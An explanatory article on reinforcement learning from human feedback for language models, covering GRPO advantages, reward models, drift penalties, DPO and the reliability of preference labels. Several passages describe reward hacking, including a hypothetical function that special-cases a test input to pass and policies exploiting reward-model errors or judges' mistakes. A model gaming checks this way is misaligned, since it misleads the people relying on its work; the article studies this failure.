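# Human feedback in training language models: preference labels, critiques and automated checks

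## What do people contribute when a language model is trained by reinforcement learning?

A large language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a very large body of text. This makes it fluent and well informed, but it doesn't make it a good assistant, because continuing a web page is a different goal from following a user's instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) makes this point in describing InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following model. Developers therefore train the model further, and reinforcement learning is one of the main methods. The model attempts tasks, each attempt gets a score based on a standard that people supply, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely.

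In reinforcement learning, the policy is the language model being trained, seen as a rule for producing answers. A rollout is one complete attempt by the policy at a prompt or task. The reward is the number the training algorithm uses as a measure of how good a rollout was.

A small programming task shows what each kind of human work adds. A user asks for a function that merges overlapping intervals, so that [1,4] and [2,6] become [1,6]. The usual solution sorts the intervals by their starting points and walks along the list, extending the current interval whenever the next one starts before the current one ends. If the function checks whether the next start is less than the current end, it leaves [1,3] and [3,5] separate, but if it checks for less than or equal to, it merges them into [1,5]. The user hasn't specified which result is right, so somebody has to decide. This example assumes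 that the user wants touching intervals merged.

### The training loop

Training repeats one cycle many times. The policy produces several rollouts for the same prompt, some kind of grader gives each a reward, and an optimiser adjusts the policy's parameters to make the better rollouts more likely. Each prompt is sampled several times because the update depends on comparing the rollouts. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) gives the example of eight attempts at a maths problem. If all eight fail or all eight succeed, there is no difference between them to learn from.

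A raw reward is a poor guide to the size of the adjustment. Success on a task that the policy nearly always solves carries little news; success on one that it nearly always fails carries a lot. Training algorithms therefore measure each reward against a baseline and call the result the advantage. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm behind InstructGPT, takes its baseline from a second network, typically about as large as the policy, which learns to predict rewards. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, dropped that network to save memory and computation and used the average reward of the group instead. The resulting algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For rollout i with reward r_i, the advantage is

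A_i = (r_i − mean) / standard deviation

where the mean and the standard deviation come from the rewards of all rollouts for that prompt.

Suppose the policy writes eight versions of the merging function, and two of them join touching intervals. Those two earn a reward of 1 and the other six earn 0, so the mean reward is 0.25 and the population standard deviation is 0.433. Each version's advantage is its reward minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation, which gives about +1.73 for a pass and −0.58 for a failure. The optimiser raises the probability of the tokens in the two passing versions and lowers it for the tokens in the six failing ones, in proportion to these advantages. GRPO also limits how far a single update can usefully shift a token's probability, and it penalises drift from a reference copy of the model.

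| Passes out of 8 | Standard deviation | Advantage of a pass | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.500 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 0 or 8 | 0 | none | none |

The last row matters because, if the grader's tests contained only clear overlaps such as [1,4] and [2,6], all eight versions would pass, every advantage would be zero, and the policy would learn nothing from the prompt. Adding one check on [1,3] and [3,5] splits the versions into groups of two and six. The person who wrote that check contributed the distinction that the whole update for this prompt depends on.

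Unanimous groups are common in practice. A policy that solves a problem 5% of the time will fail all eight attempts about two-thirds of the time. Over Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with recorded solve rates, Bay and Yearick put the share of unanimous groups at 44% for groups of eight. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards such groups and samples more. Larger groups are less likely to be unanimous, but they take more computation. DeepSeek sampled 64 answers per question.

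Dividing by the standard deviation gives larger advantages to prompts where nearly all the answers are right or nearly all are wrong, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out. Another variant, Dr. GRPO, leaves out the division for this reason. Bay and Yearick show that, for pass-or-fail rewards, the size of the update grows with the standard deviation under GRPO and with its square under Dr. GRPO. Other things being equal, a prompt with one pass in eight therefore moves the policy 66% as far as an evenly split prompt under GRPO, and 44% as far under Dr. GRPO. Whether the extra weight on unevenly split prompts is a flaw depends on the goal. In Bay and Yearick's simulation, it helped with the hardest prompts, on which Dr. GRPO stalled, but the simulation reduced each prompt to a single success probability and involved no language model.

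Two features of this arithmetic affect what people can contribute. First, the formula accepts any number as a reward, from any source. DeepSeek's rewards came from a reward model (a model that learns from people's choices to score answers), while a grader for code may return only 1 or 0. Second, the basic form of GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. If a failing version of the merging function sorts the list correctly but contains one wrong comparison sign, the update makes the correct sorting code less likely along with the wrong sign.

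### Who does what

DeepSeek's training set held about 144,000 questions. Generating 64 answers to each would produce about 9.2 million in a single pass, far more than any team could read. People therefore have to influence most answers indirectly, and their roles differ mainly in how they do so.

| Role | Contribution to the interval task | What happens to each new rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator | Writes a correct function | Nobody judges it; the policy has imitated the example |
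| Labeller | Picks the better of two versions | A reward model, fitted to many such choices, scores it |
| Critic or editor | Writes that one version fails when intervals touch at an endpoint, or repairs it | A person must read it, unless a model learns to do the critic's work |
| Rubric writer | Lists criteria, e.g. "explains how it treats touching intervals" | A language model grades it against the list |
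| Test writer | Adds a check that [1,3] and [3,5] become [1,5] | A program runs the check |

Demonstrations usually come before reinforcement learning. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and collected demonstrations for roughly 13,000 prompts. It then trained the model to reproduce them, without using a reward, in a step called supervised fine-tuning. *DeepSeekMath* describes imitation and reinforcement learning with one formula, in which every token of a demonstrated answer has a weight of 1, while in GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, the weight depends on the advantage and can be negative. Demonstrations therefore show the model what to do more of, but never mark its own answers as bad.

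*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) lists several limits of methods that infer a goal from demonstrations: someone must be able to do the task well, the learner struggles to outperform that person, and people often do not demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine. Still, demonstrations gave InstructGPT a useful start. OpenAI's evaluators preferred the model trained on demonstrations to GPT-3 with a carefully written prompt, and they preferred the model after reinforcement learning to both.

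That last gain came from labellers, who ranked four to nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. Ouyang and colleagues trained a reward model on these rankings, then ran reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts with no human labels. So labellers judge only the answers they are shown, and the reward model extrapolates from those judgments to other answers.

A critic comments on individual answers. The comment "this fails when intervals touch at an endpoint" applies to one version of a function, so somebody has to read the next version before commenting on it. An editor changes the answer directly, for example by correcting the comparison sign. Terms vary in the literature. Kaufmann and colleagues use "critique" for a judgement on a single attempt, often just good or bad, and class written comments as "natural language" and edits as "improvements". The loop described above takes only numbers,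 but some training methods also use the text. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) arranges methods by how much of the text they keep, from training on the full critique and the revised answer to reducing the judgement to a single number.

Rubric writers and test writers don't need to see any rollouts. They set a standard once for a prompt or task, and a machine applies it as often as training requires. The data company Scale AI says rubrics promote the human worker from labeller to architect of the grading criteria. It has a commercial interest in saying so, but the division of labour it describes is real. In software tasks, the standard may exist before anyone thinks of training. Tayal and colleagues give the example of an agent that must fix a reported bug, where the project's existing test suite serves as an implicit reward function.

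In some cases, people have to build both the task and its grader. The research organisation Epoch AI interviewed people about this work and reported that it began with maths and coding and has spread to office tasks such as navigating Salesforce, filing reports and manipulating spreadsheets. Interviewees found it hard to coordinate a growing number of task builders while keeping quality up.

### When the reward and the goal come apart

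When a machine applies a standard millions of times, the policy can earn a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure, which is known as reward hacking. A person reading each answer would catch some of these cases. For example, a version of the merging function that returns [1,5] whenever the input is [1,3] and [3,5], but otherwise ignores touching intervals, passes the new check. If one of the eight rollouts is such a version, it gets the same advantage as a correct solution, and the optimiser makes both more likely.

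Reward hacking is older than language models. Kaufmann and colleagues cite agents that left a game early to avoid losing points, and others that collected intermediate rewards without reaching the goal. They also note that a policy may learn to exploit the errors human judges make, so human judgement does not fully solve the problem. Epoch AI's interviewees consistently named robustness against reward hacking as a criterion of quality, and said that achieving it takes many rounds of revision to both tasks and environments.

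### Four properties for comparing the forms

*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) surveys 141 papers and derives seven qualities of good feedback from them. For language models, the properties that matter most in practice are information per judgement, accuracy, the range of tasks covered, and cost.

Information per judgement is how much a piece of feedback reveals about what the policy should change. A choice between two answers carries at most one bit. If a labeller prefers the second merging function, the reason may be the comparison sign, the comments or the length, and the label does not record which. Kaufmann and colleagues warn that reward models trained on comparisons can therefore attach the reward to the wrong feature. The test narrows the fault down to one input. The critic's sentence describes the fault and can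 also name the faulty line.

Metz and colleagues divide accuracy into precision and unbiasedness. A tired labeller who picks at random on some pairs lowers precision, but collecting more labels will average out much of the error. A labeller who always prefers the longer answer introduces a bias that more labels from the same person won't remove. Unit tests (short programs that run code on a chosen input and check the output) are normally very precise because the same code gets the same verdict each time, but that verdict can be wrong each time. For example, if the user had wanted touching intervals kept apart, the test that expects [1,3] and [3,5] to be merged would reject every correct function.

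Many requests have no checkable answer, so it matters that human feedback can cover a wide range of tasks. For example, a labeller can judge which of two short stories is better, which no unit test can do. In OpenAI's sample of customer prompts for InstructGPT, open-ended generation and brainstorming made up about 57%, against about 18% for classification and question answering. The sample dates from 2022 and is weak evidence of the present mix, but models still receive both kinds of request.

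Judging a model's output takes time, concentration and, as Metz and colleagues stress, knowledge. Many people can compare two casual replies, while coding tasks call for experts. The cost of each reward depends on both the hourly rate and how many rewards an hour of work yields. A critic who comments on one version of the merging function has to write the comment again, in some form, for the next faulty version. The test writer's check, however, can grade eight rollouts or eight million, and the only added cost is running the code.

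## How does a preference label become a reward?

When a labeller picks the better of two answers, the record contains the prompt, both answers and the choice. Training requires a numerical reward, so a reward model is trained on many such choices to score answers. Training a policy on these scores is the usual form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and three studies between 2017 and 2022 established it.

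### From simulated robots to InstructGPT

Reinforcement learning for robots and games normally relied on a reward function written by hand, which is hard to write for a task like a backflip. Having people reward the agent throughout its practice is impractical because it needs hundreds or thousands of hours of it. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, instead asked people about less than 1% of what the agent did. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better one, usually within three to five seconds. A neural network learned to predict these choices, and the agent used the network's output as its reward.

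On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 human labels per task performed nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. Results were more mixed on seven Atari games, with 5,500 labels each. Some agents matched or beat ordinary reinforcement learning, but the one playing Qbert never got past the first level. Each result with human labels came from a single run. The researchers also trained a simulated one-legged robot to do a backflip, land upright and repeat, using 900 labels they gave themselves in under an hour.

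Three years later, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts, using 64,832 comparisons. Labellers preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to the human-written originals 61% of the time. The rate was 43% for a model ten times the size that was trained only to imitate the originals. Some of the gain came from the trained models writing longer summaries. Correcting for length lowered the win rate of the larger 6.7-billion-parameter model by about five points, to roughly 65%.

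InstructGPT extended the method from one task to whatever tasks OpenAI's customers requested. Labellers preferred the outputs of its 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Labellers who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. Even so, Ouyang and colleagues describe the result as alignment to a specific group, mostly their labellers and themselves, and not to human values in general.

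### On the labeller's screen

Suppose a labeller sees the request for a function that merges overlapping intervals, with two versions of the function below it. Version A joins touching intervals and version B leaves them apart. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reproduces an early interface from the AI company Anthropic for making this kind of comparison. The labeller chats with the model, gets two candidate replies and marks a preference between them, with space for notes and an overall rating.

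The labeller's choice depends on the instructions. Stiennon and colleagues defined a good summary as one that faithfully conveys the post to someone who can't read it. OpenAI told the InstructGPT labellers to infer what the user wanted and to skip requests that were too unclear. When a user asked for something potentially harmful, labellers prioritised helpfulness when labelling the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. The same pair of answers could therefore get opposite labels at the two stages, and the reward model learned only from the training labels.

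Some interfaces ask for a plain choice between two answers. Others offer a five-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", with a tie in the middle, or an eight-point scale with no tie. According to the textbook, developers commonly reduce the strength of preference to a binary signal before training, so "much better" and "slightly better" become the same label. Rankings are quicker to collect than separate pairs, since one ranking of four answers yields six pairs and one of nine yields 36.

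One reason to ask for a comparison instead of a score out of ten is that people give consistent comparisons much more easily, as Christiano and colleagues found. They also tested both formats with a program in place of the human, which removes human inconsistency. Comparisons still worked much better on the robotics tasks, probably because reward sizes varied so widely there, but neither format was consistently better on Atari. A comparison only shows which answer was preferred, so one version of the function can be chosen even if both crash.

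### From choices to scores

The reward model usually starts as a copy of the language model after supervised fine-tuning. Developers replace its final layer, which predicts the next token, with one that outputs a single number. To train that number on choices, they need a rule that connects scores with choices, and the standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

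Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a wider gap moves it closer to 0% or 100%. Chess rating systems estimate who will win in much the same way, from the difference between the two players' ratings.

The loss for one label is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the labeller's choice. Suppose the model scores version A at 1.2 and version B at 0.4. The gap of 0.8 means that it gives A a 69% chance of being chosen. If the labeller chooses A, the loss is −log 0.69, or 0.37. If the labeller chooses B, it is −log 0.31, or 1.17. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the loss. The size of the loss gradient for each score, which determines how strongly training pushes that score up or down, equals the probability that the model gave to the rejected version. Here that is 0.31 if the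 labeller chooses A and 0.69 if the labeller chooses B, so the less expected choice has more than twice the effect.

The formula uses only the gap between two scores. Scores of 11.2 and 10.4 fit a label as well as any other pair with the same gap, so the zero point is arbitrary. For InstructGPT, OpenAI shifted the scores so that the labellers' demonstrations averaged zero. The formula also puts all answers to a prompt on one scale, so if labellers prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can reproduce their choices.

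Real labels need further handling. Christiano and colleagues counted a tie as half a vote for each clip and dropped pairs that the labeller couldn't compare. They also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, since otherwise a single mistake on an easy pair would produce a huge loss. Ouyang and colleagues collected rankings, and when they shuffled all the resulting pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass because the same answer appeared in several pairs. They fixed this by processing all pairs from one prompt together.

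The InstructGPT reward models predicted 72.4% of choices by labellers whose data they had trained on, and 69.6% of choices by other labellers. That is about as often as the labellers agreed with each other. In the summarisation study, doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8.

### From scores to the policy update

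The labeller's part is now over. The policy writes new answers to new prompts, and the reward model scores them. Before the score reaches the optimiser, developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model:

reward = score − β × log(p_now / p_start)

p_now is the probability that the current policy gives to the answer, p_start is the probability under the starting model, and β sets how strict the penalty is. Suppose that β is 0.1 and training has made version A 20 times as likely as it was at the start. The logarithm of 20 is about 3.0, so the penalty is 0.3 and the score of 1.2 becomes a reward of 0.9. Averaged over the policy's own answers, the log ratio is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the usual measure of how far the policy has moved.

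According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and keeps its answers similar to those the reward model was trained on. Even with the penalty, reinforcement learning made InstructGPT worse than GPT-3 on some public language tests. OpenAI recovered most of the loss by mixing in further training on ordinary text.

### Too much optimisation

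Reward models are open to reward hacking too, since some answers score highly because of an error in the model. If training pushes the policy far enough towards high scores, it may produce mostly such answers. Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of policies with progressively weaker drift penalties and had labellers judge the summaries. As the penalty weakened, the quality judged by labellers rose and then fell, while the quality predicted by the reward model kept rising. Eventually, the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences.

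Following the curve in detail takes more labels than most researchers can afford. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the people with a large "gold" reward model whose scores counted as the truth. It labelled 100,000 pairs, and smaller reward models learned from those labels. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed

R(d) = d(a − b log d)

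where d is the square root of the KL divergence and a and b are constants fitted to each set-up. The score peaks where log d = a/b − 1. If the formula holds beyond that point, a policy that goes 2.7 times as far as the peak, measured in d, has lost everything it gained. Larger reward models and more labels gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance.

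Random error alone wouldn't explain the fall in true quality. Gao and colleagues show that if errors were independent of quality and varied as much as quality does, about half of each gain in score would be real, so true quality would keep rising, but more slowly than the score. Since true quality fell, the errors must have a different structure. A likely cause is that the policy produces kinds of answer that no labeller compared, so their scores are guesses.

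How far a model should be allowed to drift in pursuit of reward depends on the number of labels. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) derive a limit on the achievable gain. It grows roughly with the square root of log M or of K, whichever is smaller, where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted drift, measured as KL divergence. The permitted drift should therefore grow only with the logarithm of the number of labels. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, a 500-fold increase, raises the square root of log M by only 40%. In experiments over that range, this form fitted the results far better than a straight line, although a plain logarithm fitted about as well for the smallest reward model. A 70-billion-parameter model supplied the labels, and the researchers selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a policy.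 They propose testing human preferences and policy training next.

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the drift penalty worked like stopping training early. For a given amount of drift, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty. They warn that this finding may depend on their settings. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the penalty a last-resort hedge, because it limits the damage from a faulty reward model without fixing the model. The same paper points to two reasoning projects from 2025 that left the penalty out. One of them took its rewards from fixed rules, so there was no learned reward model to exploit.

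### Why developers collect fresh labels

Repairing the reward model requires labels on the policy's current answers. Christiano and colleagues showed this by gathering all the labels at the start of training. In Pong, some of the resulting agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played endless identical rallies, because the reward model had learned only part of the goal from the early clips.

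Developers therefore often work in rounds. In each round, they sample answers from the latest policy, collect labels, retrain the reward model and train the policy again. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four such rounds with small models and simulated labels. Over-optimisation decreased over the rounds, and training each new reward model on the labels from all rounds worked much better than using only the latest batch. But for most of the methods they tried, the gains shrank after the third round, and a little over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

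### Direct preference optimisation

RLHF requires developers to train a separate reward model and then sample from the policy throughout reinforcement learning. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced a method, DPO, that skips both steps by training the policy directly on the same labelled pairs.

The idea follows from the drift penalty. Imagine a policy that has reached the best possible balance between score and penalty. For any one prompt, the score minus the penalty must then be the same for every answer. If one answer had more left over than another, the policy could do better by giving it more probability. The gap between two scores is therefore equal to the gap between the two penalties:

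r_A − r_B = β log(p_now(A) / p_start(A)) − β log(p_now(B) / p_start(B))

The right-hand side contains only probabilities that the two language models can compute. Rafailov and colleagues substitute it for the scores in the Bradley–Terry loss, so training the policy to predict the labels also fits an implicit reward model.

At the start, the policy and the starting model are identical, so the gap is 0, the predicted chance is 50% and the loss is 0.69. Training raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. With β at 0.1, the gap of 0.8 from the earlier example requires the odds of A against B to grow by a factor of e^8, or about 3,000. Shifts of about 4% on each of 200 tokens are enough, because the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. As with a reward model, pairs that the policy gets wrong have the most weight. When the researchers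 tried a simpler version without this weighting, the model's output degenerated.

In tests on models with up to six billion parameters, DPO matched or beat RLHF with PPO on summarisation and single-turn dialogue. Over-optimisation still occurs with DPO. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgements as a stand-in for true quality and found that the formula from Gao and colleagues also fitted DPO and similar methods. Basic DPO learns from a fixed set of pairs, so developers still need new labels to train it on the policy's later answers.

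### Where the labels come from now

The early datasets came from small groups of labellers in close contact with the researchers. For both the summarisation study and InstructGPT, OpenAI answered labellers' questions in a shared chat room. According to the textbook, professional workforces now produce the data for the most popular models, usually through specialist vendors that deliver it in weekly batches. Meta collected the data for Llama 2 in 14 stages. Companies also gather preferences from ordinary users, for example by showing two replies in ChatGPT and asking which is better. The 2025 dataset Arena 140K comes from Arena, a public website for comparing models.

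Leading developers publish little about their preference datasets, so it is hard to know how large they have become. The textbook reports that, as of 2026, no open model comes with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it. The largest recent public releases of human preference data are the HelpSteer datasets from the chip company NVIDIA. Many teams now use labels generated by other models, or build pairs automatically by matching a correct solution to a maths problem with an incorrect one. The mix of human and machine labels used to train the latest models is not public.

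### At most one bit per choice

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A choice between two texts has two outcomes, so on average it can't carry more than one bit, and it carries less when the outcome is predictable. In the example with a 69% chance for A, the label is worth 0.89 bits on average. At 95%, it would be worth 0.29. Labels on which people disagree at random tell the reward model less still. Richer formats have a higher ceiling:

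| What the labeller records | Possible outcomes | Maximum information |
|---|---|---|
| Choice between two answers | 2 | 1 bit |
| Five-point scale | 5 | 2.3 bits |
| Eight-point scale | 8 | 3 bits |
| Ranking of four answers | 24 | 4.6 bits |
| Ranking of nine answers | 362,880 | 18.5 bits |

Reducing a scale to a binary signal leaves at most one bit per label. A ranking of nine items gives 36 pairs but only 18.5 bits, because many of the pairs follow from the others. At one bit each, the choices in all 64,832 summary comparisons amount to at most 8 kilobytes. This small amount of information can have a large effect because the reward model starts from a language model that already represents grammar, facts and style, and the labels only have to indicate which of these matter.

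Preference labels indicate the reason for a choice indirectly. If the preferred merging function has both the right comparison sign and longer comments, the loss falls whether the reward model learns to score the sign or the comments more highly. Only other pairs, such as two versions with identical comments and different signs, can show which of the two mattered. Shorter samples would narrow down the possible reasons, but they are harder to judge. Christiano and colleagues found that longer clips were more informative per clip but less informative per frame, and that people needed a while to understand what was happening in very short ones.

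With enough pairs, much of the ambiguity in preference labels resolves. Stiennon and colleagues had labellers make small improvements to summaries. Their larger reward model scored the improved version higher 82.8% of the time, and a separate group of people preferred it 84.1% of the time. When the improvement made the summary shorter, the reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time, while people still chose it 76.4% of the time. Longer summaries had often won in the training data, and the labels didn't record whether people preferred them for their content or their length.

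## How reliable are preference labels, and what do they wrongly teach?

The labellers who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons (±1.5 points), compared with the 50% expected from random choices. Ouyang and colleagues also hired a second group from the same vendors without the screening test that the first group had to pass, and this group agreed more often, on 77.3% of comparisons. In OpenAI's earlier work on summaries, Stiennon and colleagues found similar rates, with 72% agreement among labellers in the training data and about 73% among the researchers themselves.

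### From agreement to accuracy

Suppose that every pair has one right answer and that each labeller finds it with probability p, independently of the others. Two labellers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

An agreement rate of 73% gives a p of about 0.84, so roughly one label in six is wrong. At 77.3%, p is 0.87.

We can partly check this estimate with repeated labels. If labellers are right 83% of the time, a majority vote of three is right 92% of the time and should match a researcher's choice on about 79% of pairs. Stiennon and colleagues measured 77%, up from 72% for single labels. The small shortfall may be due to chance, or labellers may tend to make mistakes on the same pairs.

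Some pairs are harder than others. Agreement between researchers ranged from about 65% on the hardest comparisons to about 80% on the easiest. In the extreme case, if everyone got the same 46% of pairs right and guessed on the rest, agreement would still be 73%, but average accuracy would also be only 73%, and a majority vote would do no better than a single label. So 84% is an upper limit on average accuracy, reached only if all pairs are equally hard.

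Newer datasets usually report Cohen's κ, which discounts the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

When annotators choose each answer half the time, 73% agreement corresponds to a κ of 0.46. For scales with several steps, a weighted κ penalises large disagreements more than small ones. The figures below come from *Diverging Preferences* (2024), which analyses two existing datasets, and from two papers on NVIDIA's data, *HelpSteer2* (2024) and *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025).

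| Labels | Weighted κ |
|---|---|
| MultiPref, preferences | 0.268 |
| HelpSteer2, preferences | 0.389 |
| HelpSteer2, helpfulness ratings before cleaning | 0.465 |
| HelpSteer2, helpfulness ratings after cleaning | 0.706 |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | 0.890 |

This table does not show that annotators have become much more reliable. HelpSteer2 raised agreement from 0.465 to 0.706 by removing annotators who consistently disagreed with others and keeping only the three most similar of up to five ratings per answer. Selecting labels this way raises agreement even if it doesn't improve accuracy. On a yes-or-no question, at least three of any five answers match, so keeping the three most similar would produce perfect agreement even if all five people answered by flipping coins. A κ of 0.890 is hard to interpret without knowing how many labels the curators discarded first.

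### Carelessness, taste and missing opinions

The calculation above assumed that each pair has a right answer. Without that assumption, 73% agreement need not involve any mistakes. If 84% of people prefer one answer and 16% prefer the other, two people picked at random will also agree 73% of the time. Labellers could split this way over the merging function, because one careful labeller might want touching intervals joined and another might want them kept apart.

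Annotators often disagree about which answer is better. MultiPref contains about 10,000 pairs with four annotations each. *Diverging Preferences* counts about 39% of these pairs as disagreements over the better answer, after setting aside those where nobody had more than a slight preference. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) attributes disagreement to ambiguous wording, personal interpretation and differing values. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) cites a dataset of safety judgements in which demographic factors predicted who disagreed, which would not be expected if the disagreements were simply lapses of attention.

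One way to distinguish careless ratings from real preferences is to have the same person rate similar items more than once. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for such cases in two datasets: PRISM, in which people from many countries rated chatbot answers, and PluriHarms, in which people rated how harmful prompts were. The same person's scores for similar items differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 20% of cases in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms. One person rated a request to override a reactor's safety controls at 100 in one wording and 0 in another. Another rated the same routine reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

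Ghafouri and colleagues then classified 44 cases from PRISM in which the prompt and answer were identical but the scores were far apart. They attributed 57% to people having no real opinion, as with the greeting, and 32% to opinions formed on the spot. For example, one person rated the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and 54. Such an answer can seem balanced on one day and evasive on another. In another 9%, the person seemed to have misread the task. The classification covers only inconsistent cases, so these percentages don't describe ratings in general. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many comparisons reflect stable preferences, especially those between a clearly good and a clearly bad answer.

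Asking the same person to label a comparison twice doesn't reveal whether different people interpret the instructions differently. Someone who always takes "helpful" to mean informative will give consistent labels, and so will someone who always takes it to mean emotionally supportive. The two disagree because they are answering different questions, so the developer should clarify the instructions before collecting more labels.

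### One score for everybody

A reward model trained on pooled labels can't separate these causes. If 84% of labellers choose version A of the function, the Bradley–Terry formula sets its score ln(0.84/0.16) ≈ 1.66 above version B's. The gap is the same whether the other 16% clicked carelessly or preferred version B.

If the 16% were slips, version A is better for everyone, and the noise has only made the gap between their scores too small. If they were real preferences, training still pushes the policy towards version A for every user, including those who want B. With an even split, the two scores are equal, so the reward model treats the choice as unimportant even if every labeller felt strongly about it. *Hidden Consensus* warns that methods meant to respect diverse preferences can still fail to reflect them if their last step is to select a single target answer.

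Inconsistent labels can also shift the average rating. In PluriHarms, annotators with above-median inconsistency rated prompts 13 points less harmful than the others, and removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is biased towards permissiveness. Random answering could also explain the lower ratings, because someone who answers at random will average near the middle of the scale, which lowers the mean for any prompt that careful people rate as very harmful. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering out inconsistent annotators produces a better reward model.

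### What people reward besides quality

Even a consistent labeller may respond to something other than the quality the developer wants. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, measured this in PRISM, a dataset in which 1,396 participants rated 29,347 answers from 21 language models. Each participant scored up to four answers to the same prompt, so the researchers could compare answers within a conversation while controlling for the model and the position on the screen. An answer one standard deviation longer than the others scored 5.56 points higher on the 100-point scale. The same increase in relevance to the prompt added only 3.69 points. More lists and headings added 1.93 points per standard deviation, while more refusals or disclaimers lowered the score by 2.14.

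People may have been right to favour longer answers, which could contain more information. Participants perceived longer answers as more factual and informative, but the study didn't independently measure whether they were. The features also left most individual choices unexplained. When participants later compared two samples from the same model, the estimated weights predicted the preferred one only 54.8% of the time, against 50% by chance. A small, consistent preference can still matter once a reward model has learned it from thousands of labels, as happened with length in the summarisation study.

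Preference labels favour longer responses across datasets. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) measures how strongly labels encourage a trait, with positive values for traits that people favour. Verbosity scored +0.34 in MultiPref, +0.26 in PRISM and +0.16 in general data from the Arena website. Bold and italic text scored +0.17 in MultiPref but close to zero in PRISM. Politeness was favoured in both MultiPref and PRISM but made no difference in Arena.

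These studies tested features researchers had thought of in advance. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, instead extracted the features from the data. For each pair of answers, they converted both into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning, and subtracted one from the other. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, to rebuild each difference from about four of 32 features. A language model described each feature after seeing pairs where that feature was strong, and the researchers kept only descriptions that also fit other pairs. They then estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred, holding the difference in length constant. They left out prompts with objectively correct answers.

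| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Arena | Headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| Arena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| Reddit | Gives a definitive, unqualified answer | +8 |
| PRISM | Asserts definitive opinions instead of staying neutral | −8 |
| Community Alignment | Uses paragraphs instead of bullet points | −48 |
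| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |

On average, these features captured 67% of the improvement over chance that a full reward model achieved. They are only correlated with annotators' preferences, but a reward model learns from correlations too. Hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation for the last row, because three-quarters of the Community Alignment annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. When Movva and colleagues read the examples, they found that sustainability had little to do with the prompts. A reward model could nevertheless learn to penalise mentions of sustainability everywhere, including in answers to people who had asked about it.

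Whether people prefer confident answers depends on the dataset. In HH-RLHF, people disliked hedging, which fits earlier findings that training on this dataset makes models overconfident. In PRISM, where many conversations concerned topics such as abortion and religion, people marked down definite opinions but also disliked a refusal to take any stance. Movva and colleagues found other reversals, such as flippant jokes, which people liked on Reddit and Arena but disliked in HH-RLHF. Developers who mix such datasets train one reward model on conflicting standards.

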